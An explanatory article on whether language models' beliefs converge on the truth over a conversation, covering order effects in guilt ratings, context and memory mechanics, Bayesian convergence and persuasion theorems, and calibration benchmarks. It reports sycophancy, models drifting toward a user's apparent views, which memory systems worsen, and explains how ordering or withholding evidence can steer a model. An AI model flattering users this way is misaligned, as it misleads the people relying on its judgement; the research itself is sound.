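# Do conversations with language models converge on accurate beliefs, or does the order of evidence steer them?

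## What a model's belief is and how a conversation can change it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given input from a user or developer, it writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many people now ask these models to weigh evidence, for example to judge a medical claim or talk through a court case. Over a long conversation, a model's answer to a question can change, sometimes because the user has supplied good evidence and sometimes for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Researchers have begun to measure whether added evidence and discussion bring the answers closer to the truth, and how much the answers depend on how the conversation is arranged.

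Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. The models rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) after seeing the first part, and again with both parts in front of them. GPT-4o's final ratings averaged 4.24 when the incriminating part came first and 6.04 when it came last, which put the two averages on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 5.5. The order made less difference to GPT-5.2, whose final ratings averaged 4.75 when the incriminating part came first and 5.35 when it came last. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and has since replaced it with newer models.

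### How a conversation reaches the model

The context is all the text a model can read when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. A turn is one message, from the user or the model. For each reply, the model's input is the whole conversation so far, and the reply is then added to the input for the next one. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models. Each request is "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, a developer sends the earlier messages again. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers, but it still bills every earlier token as input.

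A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, hold what it learned in training, and a conversation doesn't change them. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI may later train its models on a user's chats if the user's settings allow it, but that happens outside the conversation. So if an answer changes between the third turn and the thirtieth, the cause is the added text or the randomness with which models usually pick each token.

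The model also has no private record to check the transcript against. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can write Claude's earlier turns themselves. Experimenters use this to alter one of the model's replies in a finished conversation and see whether the final answer changes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones when a user reveals a task piece by piece. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Among the 157 conversations with a plain right or wrong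 outcome, 48.4% had a replacement that turned failure into success. Rerunning a model can improve a bad result by luck, but in a control on Qwen3-14B, editing the conversation improved results more than replaying it unedited. Most single replacements changed nothing, and the sample included only conversations that had gone badly. Blanking all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations, good and bad, raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

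A model's earlier replies can cause ordinary mistakes in its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context pollution" for errors and habits of style that carry over from one reply to the next. In one example, a user asks for code that uses a statistical method called UMAP and later asks for a different method, t-SNE. The model copies a setting from the old code into the new, where it causes a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model writes the new code correctly.

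A model does not always receive the full text of a very long conversation. Recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, accept up to a million tokens, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a remedy in which Claude replaces the older turns with a summary. The model then works from its own summary of the early evidence, which can leave out information needed in a later turn.

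Memory features add text from outside the conversation. ChatGPT has kept notes at users' request since April 2024 and has drawn on past chats since April 2025. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a larger system, introduced in 2026, in which a background process condenses many conversations into material that feeds into new ones. OpenAI also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. An apparently empty chat may therefore start with text about the user's opinions.

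Storing a conversation as memories can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward what the user seems to think without a reason in the evidence. *PersistBench* (2026) defines one form of sycophancy as stored beliefs about the user swaying an answer that ought to be neutral, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for the same failure in agents with long-term memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that received the earlier chat itself. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems made sycophancy worse, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chat.

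### What counts as a belief

The easiest belief to measure is a model's stated belief, which is the answer, rating or probability it gives when asked, such as the guilt ratings above. This measure works with any model, but it is coarse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) collected some 13,000 stated probabilities from each of several models, and those that wrote the number out used fewer than 100 distinct values.

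A finer measure uses the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a model a record of coin tosses, asks for the next outcome as H or T, and compares the probabilities of H and T at the first token of the reply. A model might give H a probability of 55% in one context and 95% in another. Its most likely answer would be H both times, and only the token probabilities would show the difference.

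Researchers can also infer a model's beliefs from what it does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, set tasks in which the choice of a tool or an action implies a stance, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies something about veganism. They had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions, and compared each model's positions before and after. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%, compared with 24.9% and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 thus changed its stated beliefs more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, although the two changed their actions about equally often. Any estimate of how far a conversation moved a model therefore depends a good deal on whether it measures statements or actions.

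These measures can be used without deciding whether the model is convinced of anything. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, consider token probabilities and self-reported confidence unreliable measures of belief, so they have a second model read the first one's reasoning and score the belief it expresses from 0 to 1. They say they use the word "belief" loosely and leave aside whether models hold beliefs the way humans do. Geng and colleagues add that outward signs of belief need not match any internal belief, and that psychologists have long known this about people. In this section, "belief" means a measurable disposition to answer or act in a certain way, which leaves open whether a changed answer reflects more than compliance.

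### Why order should not matter

Probability theory supplies a standard for how a belief ought to respond to evidence. The prior is the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The rule that connects them, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Then:

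posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

If a claim has prior odds of 1 and three pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 4, 1/2 and 3, the final odds are 1 × 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86. The table shows the probability after each piece of evidence for three of the six possible orders.

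| Order of the ratios | After one piece | After two | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1/2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1/2, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 3, 4, 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The intermediate beliefs differ widely, and someone who stopped after two pieces of evidence would hold quite different views depending on the order. But the final belief is always the same, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence is the change in the log odds that a piece of evidence produces, and researchers sometimes state it in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The three pieces weigh about 6.0, −3.0 and 4.8 decibans, for a total of 7.8. Decibans allow a fair comparison between a model that started at 0.5 and one that started at 0.9.

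The example assumes that each piece of evidence has the same force whatever came before it, but real evidence often overlaps. If two newspapers reprint the same agency report, the first one a reader sees may deserve a ratio of 4 and the second a ratio of 1, since it adds nothing. The total is again the same whichever paper the reader opens first. In general, the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B. Bessis and colleagues use this identity to argue that the order of the evidence should have made no difference to the guilt ratings.

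One exception, perhaps only an apparent one, is that the order of events can itself be evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) discusses a murder defendant who describes the killer as a huge Samoan, in a case where a consultant's review of the DNA evidence supports the story. If the defendant spoke before hearing of the review, he took the risk that it would contradict him, and it didn't. If he already knew of it, he may have made up a story to fit. A full account of the case would state which came first, and that fact stays the same however a lawyer or a user arranges the account.

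An order effect is a difference in the final answer caused only by the order in which the same evidence appears. Primacy is extra influence from the earliest evidence, and recency is extra influence from the latest. The guilt ratings show recency. These terms come from psychology, where Hogarth and Einhorn did the classic work on people, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recounts. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from scattered measurements. Given a fixed set of observations, the Gaussian process reached the same final state in every order, but the language model's results could differ.

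### Settling, being right and being steered

A model's answer converges when it stops changing as the conversation continues, which can be checked by repeating the question after every turn. Convergence alone doesn't show that the model used the evidence or reached the truth, since a model that ignored everything after the first message would converge immediately. Testing whether models converge on the truth requires questions with known answers.

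Igoe and colleagues ran such a test with hypotheses from biology, revealing up to sixteen experimental results one at a time. Every model they tested put more probability on the correct answer as the results came in. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false.

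The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to every true hypothesis and 0.1 to every false one. It sorts them perfectly, yet if half the hypotheses are true, its score is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the claims turn out true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol erred in the same direction, with probabilities that were mostly too low. Calibration isn't enough either, because the forecaster who always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this set, half of which is true, but doesn't distinguish true hypotheses from false ones.

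A person who chooses only the order of the evidence can steer a model's answer if order affects that answer in a predictable direction. This could happen even with a model that is accurate on average, if it sides with whoever spoke last in close cases. The guilt ratings do show a predictable effect, since they are lower when the exonerating evidence comes second. We cannot tell which order brought GPT-4o nearer the truth, because Bessis and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings and not with a correct answer, but two different averages for the same evidence cannot both be right. Leaving evidence out is a more powerful way to steer the answer than reordering it, and can mislead even a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule exactly, if that reasoner does not know that anything is missing.

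## What probability theory says about convergence, order and selection

Between 1949 and 1982, mathematicians and economists proved several theorems about what happens when people repeatedly update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some concern whether one reasoner reaches the truth, and others whether two reasoners come to agree. All of them require conditions that an ordinary chat can fail to meet.

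### The martingale property

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, and a reasoner gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The reasoner's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Heads would raise its probability that the coin is biased to 0.40/0.65, about 0.62, and tails would lower it to 0.10/0.35, about 0.29. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, and the expected probability after the toss is 0.65 × (0.40/0.65) + 0.35 × (0.10/0.35) = 0.5, the same as before the toss.

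The same balance holds for any claim H and any evidence. If e stands for each result the evidence might have, the expected posterior is

Σ P(e) × P(H given e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second works because exactly one of the results must occur, so each case in which H is true falls under exactly one result. A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value, and a coherent reasoner's beliefs meet this condition. A reasoner who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have reason to be more confident today. Paul Lévy published the identity in 1936, as Locker (2009) recounts in *Doob at Lyon*.

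The expectation in this argument uses the reasoner's own probabilities. Someone who knows that the coin is biased expects heads 80% of the time, and so expects the reasoner's belief in the bias to rise from 0.5 to about 0.55. If 80% of the coins in a box are biased and the reasoner starts at 0.5 for each, its average belief after one toss will be about 0.53. The reasoner applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so this upward drift comes entirely from its prior. Similarly, a reasoner who says 0.6 about claims that turn out true 80% of the time will tend to move further in the direction it already leans, which looks like belief entrenchment. Drift in a test on real questions, such as the Martingale Score of He and colleagues, therefore shows faulty updating only if the starting probabilities are calibrated.

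### When evidence leads to the truth

In 1949 Joseph Doob used martingales to show that a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs converge on the truth under broad conditions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the exact statement and a full proof. In the theorem, each hypothesis specifies a different probability distribution for the observations. The true hypothesis is drawn at random from the reasoner's prior, and the observations are then drawn independently from the distribution that hypothesis specifies. As the number of observations grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis with probability 1.

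The proof has two main steps. First, a posterior probability is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, and any such martingale converges. Second, the long-run frequencies in an infinite record determine the true distribution, which identifies the true hypothesis because no other hypothesis shares that distribution. The posterior probability must therefore converge to 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for any other.

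The weight of evidence shows how quickly this happens for the coin. Each head adds 2.0 decibans in favor of the bias, and each tail subtracts 4.0. On average, a toss adds about 0.8 decibans if the coin is biased and subtracts about 1.0 if it is fair. After 100 tosses of a biased coin, the expected total is about 84 decibans, or odds of more than 100 million to one.

The phrase "with probability 1" again refers to the reasoner's own prior. Miller discusses the objection that a prior could put all its weight on a single hypothesis. The theorem would still apply, but the reasoner would never learn that any other hypothesis was true. Miller replies that with a well-chosen prior the exceptions are negligible in many practical models, but concedes that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether convergence holds at any particular value. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* describes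 the result as Bayesian reasoners being sure that they will find the truth, which is weaker than a guarantee that they will. In 1965, Schwartz proved a theorem that applies to each possible truth separately. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that this theorem adds assumptions, including that the prior gives some weight to hypotheses close to the truth.

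When a reasoner's likelihoods are wrong, accurate evidence can make it more certain of a false conclusion. Suppose the reasoner considers only a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time, but the coin really lands heads 65% of the time. Each toss then subtracts an average of 0.07 decibans from the evidence for the 80% bias, and after enough tosses the reasoner is almost certain that the coin is fair. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, each toss adds an average of 0.24 decibans, and the reasoner becomes almost certain of the 80% bias. A language model faces the same problem when a user asks it to choose between two diagnoses and the patient has a third disease.

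A chat can also break the assumption about how the observations arise. A user who pastes five articles has chosen them, perhaps from fifty, and two of the five may rest on the same study. A model that treats them as five independent draws from everything written on the subject is using the wrong likelihoods, even if it judges each article correctly. Doob's theorem also describes what happens as the number of observations grows without bound, and most chats end after a handful.

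### Why shared evidence may not bring agreement

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins of the University of California, Berkeley, studied two reasoners who start with different priors and watch the same events. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both can be certain that, after enough observations, their probabilities for every future event will come within any chosen margin of each other and stay there. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes this as agreement among rational agents who are "not too opinionated".

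Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts with a probability of 0.11 for heads and the other with 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss are about 0.01 apart. But the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, including events that depend on the whole future sequence, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

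The theorem also concerns predictions of what the reasoners will observe, and two people can agree on those while disagreeing about the explanation. Suppose a source reports repeatedly on whether a claim is true, with independent errors. An honest source is right 80% of the time, and a deceptive one is wrong 80% of the time. Ann thinks the source is honest with probability 0.9, Ben thinks so with probability 0.2, and both start with a probability of 0.5 for the claim. If the first report supports the claim, Bayes' rule raises Ann's probability for it to 0.74 and lowers Ben's to 0.32. If 80% of a long series of reports support the claim, Ann approaches 0.9 and Ben approaches 0.2. By then they make the same prediction about the next report, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they will never agree about the claim. A true claim with an honest source produces the same pattern of reports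 as a false claim with a deceptive one, so the example doesn't meet Doob's condition that different hypotheses make different predictions.

*Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, applies this kind of reasoning to the September 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans polled were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, 73% of Democrats believed Ford, and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. This split could arise even if everyone reasoned well, though the polls don't show that anyone did. In the paper's simple model, evidence bears on a background assumption, such as the reliability of a source, and the assumption bears on the claim. The disagreement about the claim equals the disagreement about the assumption multiplied by how much the assumption matters to the claim. By itself,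 this model can't produce opposite shifts in two people's beliefs, so the paper relies on earlier work by Jern, Chang and Kemp for that stronger result.

In a chat, such assumptions can come from training, a developer's instructions, stored memories or an early remark by the user. If a user writes that a certain laboratory has a record of fabricating data, the model has a reason to discount that laboratory's results, whether the remark comes before or after them. So if two users paste in the same articles and get different answers, the model may still have weighed the articles correctly both times. A comparison can isolate the effect of order only if it holds the rest of the context fixed.

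### Agreement through exchanged opinions

The results so far concern evidence that everyone sees. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the economist Robert Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a prior but have seen different evidence, and who tell each other only their conclusions. He proved that if their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. People reach common knowledge of their probabilities if they state them to each other and trust each other.

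The proof is short. If the posteriors are common knowledge, both people know that the real situation lies in a particular set of possible situations, and neither person's posterior varies within that set. Suppose the first person's posterior is 0.7 whichever part of the set her evidence points to. The probability of the claim given the whole set is an average of these posteriors, so it is also 0.7. By the same argument, the second person's posterior equals that probability, so it is 0.7 too.

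Aumann illustrates the theorem with two people who each privately toss the same coin once. Neither knows the coin's bias, and both start by treating every bias as equally likely. One sees heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The other sees tails and says 1/3. Each can work out from these numbers what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses, so they may need to exchange probabilities several times before they agree.

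Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that these rounds end in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. Reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many rounds. In some cases both people repeat the same conflicting numbers in every round until the last, when they agree.

People can reach agreement in this way without using all their evidence. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin flip and want to know whether the results match. Each says 0.5 whatever they see, so neither learns what the other saw, and they agree on 0.5 forever, although their two observations together would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such failures are rare. The example suggests why, since it depends on both coins being exactly fair. If both landed heads 60% of the time, a person who saw heads would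 say 0.6 and one who saw tails would say 0.4, so each would learn what the other saw.

The same two economists, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, later proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that almost any exchange of probabilities could be rational. In one example, two people agree on 1/4 for four statements in a row and then jump together to 3/4. They exclude only exchanges in which one person claims complete certainty and the other disagrees. So a transcript of two models' stated beliefs, however erratic, can't show that either model reasoned badly unless the experimenter also knows what evidence each model had.

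Aumann's conditions rarely hold between a user and a model. The two do not share a prior, and the user may not believe the opinion they state. An informed user's opinion is still evidence, so a model that moves somewhat toward it may be reasoning well. But if an uninformed user could have moved the model just as far by stating the opposite opinion, the model's agreement is not evidence for or against the claim. Two copies of one model come closer to sharing a prior, but if they have read the same text, neither has evidence the other lacks.

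### Reordering and selecting the same tosses

Suppose ten tosses of the coin from the first example give five heads and five tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With even prior odds, the final odds are 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ = 0.107, a probability of about 0.10. Someone who reveals all the heads first raises the reasoner's probability to 0.91 halfway through, and someone who reveals all the tails first lowers it to 0.01, but both orders end at 0.10.

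By contrast, if someone shows the reasoner only the five heads, as if they were all the tosses, the reasoner calculates odds of 1.6⁵ = 10.5 and a probability of 0.91. The tosses are genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the reasoner has used the probability that five tosses would all land heads instead of the probability that this person would show it five heads. A reasoner who knows about the selection can correct for it, by an amount that depends on how the selection worked.

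| What the receiver knows about the sender | Probability of bias after seeing five heads |
|---|---|
| Made five tosses and showed them all | 0.91 |
| Made ten tosses and shows five heads whenever there are at least five | 0.61 |
| Equally likely to have made five tosses and shown them all, or to have made ten and hidden the tails | 0.56 |
| Kept tossing until there were five heads to show | 0.50 |
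| Made ten tosses and hid all the tails | 0.10 |

In the last row, the receiver can work out the whole record, because five heads out of ten tosses imply five hidden tails. In the row above, the five heads don't help the receiver tell which coin was tossed, since anyone who tosses long enough will get five heads from either coin. In the third row, the receiver thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender hid some tails. That suspicion alone lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.56, because a fair coin is far more likely to give five heads in ten tosses than five in five.

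Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, calculate how much a buyer should discount a favorable test result when the seller runs an unknown number of tests and shows one favorable result if there is one. The product is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose a good product always passes a test, a bad one passes one time in five, and the seller runs two tests on average, following the distribution they assume. If the buyer treats a pass as the result of a single test, the probability that the product is good is 0.83. But a bad product has a one in three chance of passing at least once, so a buyer who understands how the seller chooses what to show should put the probability at 0.75.

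### Persuading someone who knows the rules

A careful receiver can still be influenced. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, studies a sender who designs an investigation, commits to it publicly and reports the result truthfully. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) presents the theory, then uses language models in both roles.

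The standard example is a prosecutor who wants convictions, facing a judge who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge never convicts if the prosecutor presents nothing, and convicts in 30% of cases if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and the judge convicts them. The judge is certain that the other 40% are innocent.

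The judge knows how the investigation works and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The martingale property still holds, since the average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the prior. Because each conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5 and the average must be 0.3, the judge can convict in at most 60% of cases. So the prosecutor cannot shift the judge's average belief but can make the posterior reach the conviction threshold as often as possible. The judge's verdicts are no more accurate than before. Acquitting everyone would be wrong in 30% of cases, and the verdicts after the investigation are also wrong in 30%, but the errors are now convictions of innocent people. A user who needs only a yes or a no from a model could use the same method by choosing which test to run.

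The prosecutor in this example can't secretly investigate further. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the sender runs one public experiment, may then run others in private, and shows only the results that help. The receiver doesn't know how many private experiments the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this number, and the sender's best public experiment leaves beliefs that selective disclosure could shift further in the sender's favor, the sender always does worse than under full commitment.

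For example, an investor might put in nothing if the probability that a project is good is below 1/3, two units if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three units if it is higher. If the prior is 0.2, the sender's best public experiment raises the probability to exactly 1/3 in 60% of cases and lowers it to 0 in the rest. But at 1/3 the sender has an incentive to run a decisive private test and reveal the result only if the project is good, which would bring in a third unit. An investor who suspects this will treat silence as evidence that the project is bad and lower their probability below 1/3, so the original plan fails. The prosecutor's plan can still work, because a posterior of 0.5 is already enough for a conviction and no further evidence could change a posterior of certain innocence.

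Arieli and Stewart find that a sender who cannot commit can often do as well as one who can commit fully. Their main result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, which lets the receiver respond to an unexpected disclosure by believing something the disclosed evidence contradicts. The threat of this response deters the sender from revealing more. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept conclusive evidence, which seems the better assumption for a language model reading a document it has no reason to doubt.

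If the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments the sender can run privately, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by running that many and showing every result. Someone talking to a language model usually can't prove this. A user who tossed a coin only five times and got five heads can't show that there were no other tosses, and a model that assumes the user hid tails would underestimate the probability that the coin is biased.

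## Tests in which evidence accumulates and the right answer is known

Researchers test whether evidence brings a language model closer to the truth by giving it evidence about a question whose answer they know and scoring its stated beliefs. In most of these tests the evidence is short and neatly formatted, and nobody has falsified it or selected it to mislead. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model would cope with a user who tosses a coin ten times and reports only the five heads. A bad score is more informative, because the model failed under favorable conditions.

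### Forecasting the results of biology experiments

EDB-Bio, which Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific released in October 2026, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. Some are about whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells, and others are about whether such a line needs a certain gene to grow or whether a genetic variant affects a human trait. A real measurement settles each hypothesis, but the model never sees it. Instead, the model sees up to 16 other results, some closely related to the question and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden measurement supports the hypothesis.

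One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. Two of the six results given as evidence concern the same drug and gene. The drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach cancer cells, and the other three results are irrelevant. The hidden measurement supported the hypothesis, but this evidence wasn't enough for anyone to be sure of that.

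To track the models' beliefs, Igoe and colleagues took 768 of the hypotheses and asked about each one 17 times, first with no results, then with one, and so on up to 16. Each question was a fresh prompt, so a model never saw its earlier answers. All the models moved toward the correct answer, but some moved only slightly. Claude Opus 5 moved an average of 1.4 decibans toward the truth, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.58. On the question of which genes cancer cells need, the gains for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too small to distinguish from zero.

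On the main test, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. They were better at ranking hypotheses. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, Claude Opus 5 would give the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%.

The design of the test may explain part of this gap. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, and cancer cells need the gene in about 10% of gene and cell line pairs, but Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be true. A model that assumed the usual rate of 9% would start about 10 decibans too low. The results fit this explanation, since published genetic associations are mostly positive and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 on those, well ahead of the constant forecast.

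Rescaling the probabilities, using the known answers to other questions in the test, improved the overall scores to 0.200 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' answers therefore contained useful information, but the stated probabilities were on the wrong scale. This correction requires questions with known answers, which a user asking about a new subject rarely has. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

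### Overreaction and underreaction

A model can change its stated probability in the right direction but by the wrong amount. To measure this, Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each change with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true after changes of that size.

Suppose a model raises its probability for a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8 after reading a result. Its odds rise from 1 to 4, an update of 6.0 decibans. If the update is the right size, hypotheses that receive it should have four times the odds of being true as hypotheses that the model also put at 0.5 but barely updated. The slope is how many decibans the real odds change for each deciban of the model's update. A slope of 1 means that the model updates by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means that it overreacts.

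Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. At that slope, a model that moved from 0.50 to 0.80, an update of 6.0 decibans, should have moved only 0.8 decibans, to about 0.54. The best slope was 0.89, for a version of the same model that Igoe and colleagues had trained on this task. At that slope, the model should have moved to 0.77. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between these two.

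These slopes probably exaggerate the overreaction somewhat. Models that write out a probability may give different numbers when asked the same question twice, and the analysis counts this random variation as a response to evidence. But one trained version always gives the same number for the same prompt, and its slope was still only 0.41.

A model can overreact to single results and still gain little overall, because a large move up after one result and a large move down after the next can leave it close to where it began.

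An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 14.8 billion parameters (weights) from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. For two competing claims, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a piece of evidence after reading one claim, and again after reading the other instead. The ratio of these probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, which gives how far its odds between the claims should move under Bayes' theorem. The researchers then measured how far the odds actually moved.

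Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual moves across 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. But every model moved too little. The largest Qwen 2.5 model moved on average about 0.48 decibans for each deciban its own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this shortfall, but they found it was greater when the evidence was less probable text.

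Imran and colleagues compare a model's belief updates with its own likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues compare them with what turned out to be true. If a model's likelihoods imply that a result is worth 10 decibans, the model updates by 5, and the result is really worth 2, then the model underreacts by Imran and colleagues' standard and overreacts by Igoe and colleagues'. The coefficient therefore measures consistency, and a model could score well on it while moving steadily away from the truth.

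The kind of evidence can matter too. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B what cards a poker opponent might hold. Its 1,084 stated beliefs were slightly closer to an estimate based on the visible cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's bets. The model seems to have given the bets too little weight.

### The position of a piece of evidence

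Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the position of a strong piece of evidence matters. They took one result that clearly supported a hypothesis and placed it first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and always appeared in the same order. A model that follows Bayes' rule would give the same probability in all four cases.

The table shows how much higher a model's belief was when the strong result came first than when it came later. Ibis0 is Igoe and colleagues' name for the versions of Qwen3 they trained.

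| Model | Brier score | Advantage of first position (decibans) | Error in combining opposed results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
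| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

Four of the seven models showed primacy, giving more weight to the strong result when it came first. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, is enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.56. Claude Opus 5 gave the strong result slightly less weight when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect. Writing out their reasoning before answering reduced the advantage of the first position by about 0.5 decibans in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, although the estimate for Qwen3 is imprecise.

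All of these effects are small, but the test was mild. It had only one strong result, with no opposing result of similar strength, and the whole list arrived in a single message. By contrast, when GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated guilt, the two halves of the case pointed to opposite conclusions.

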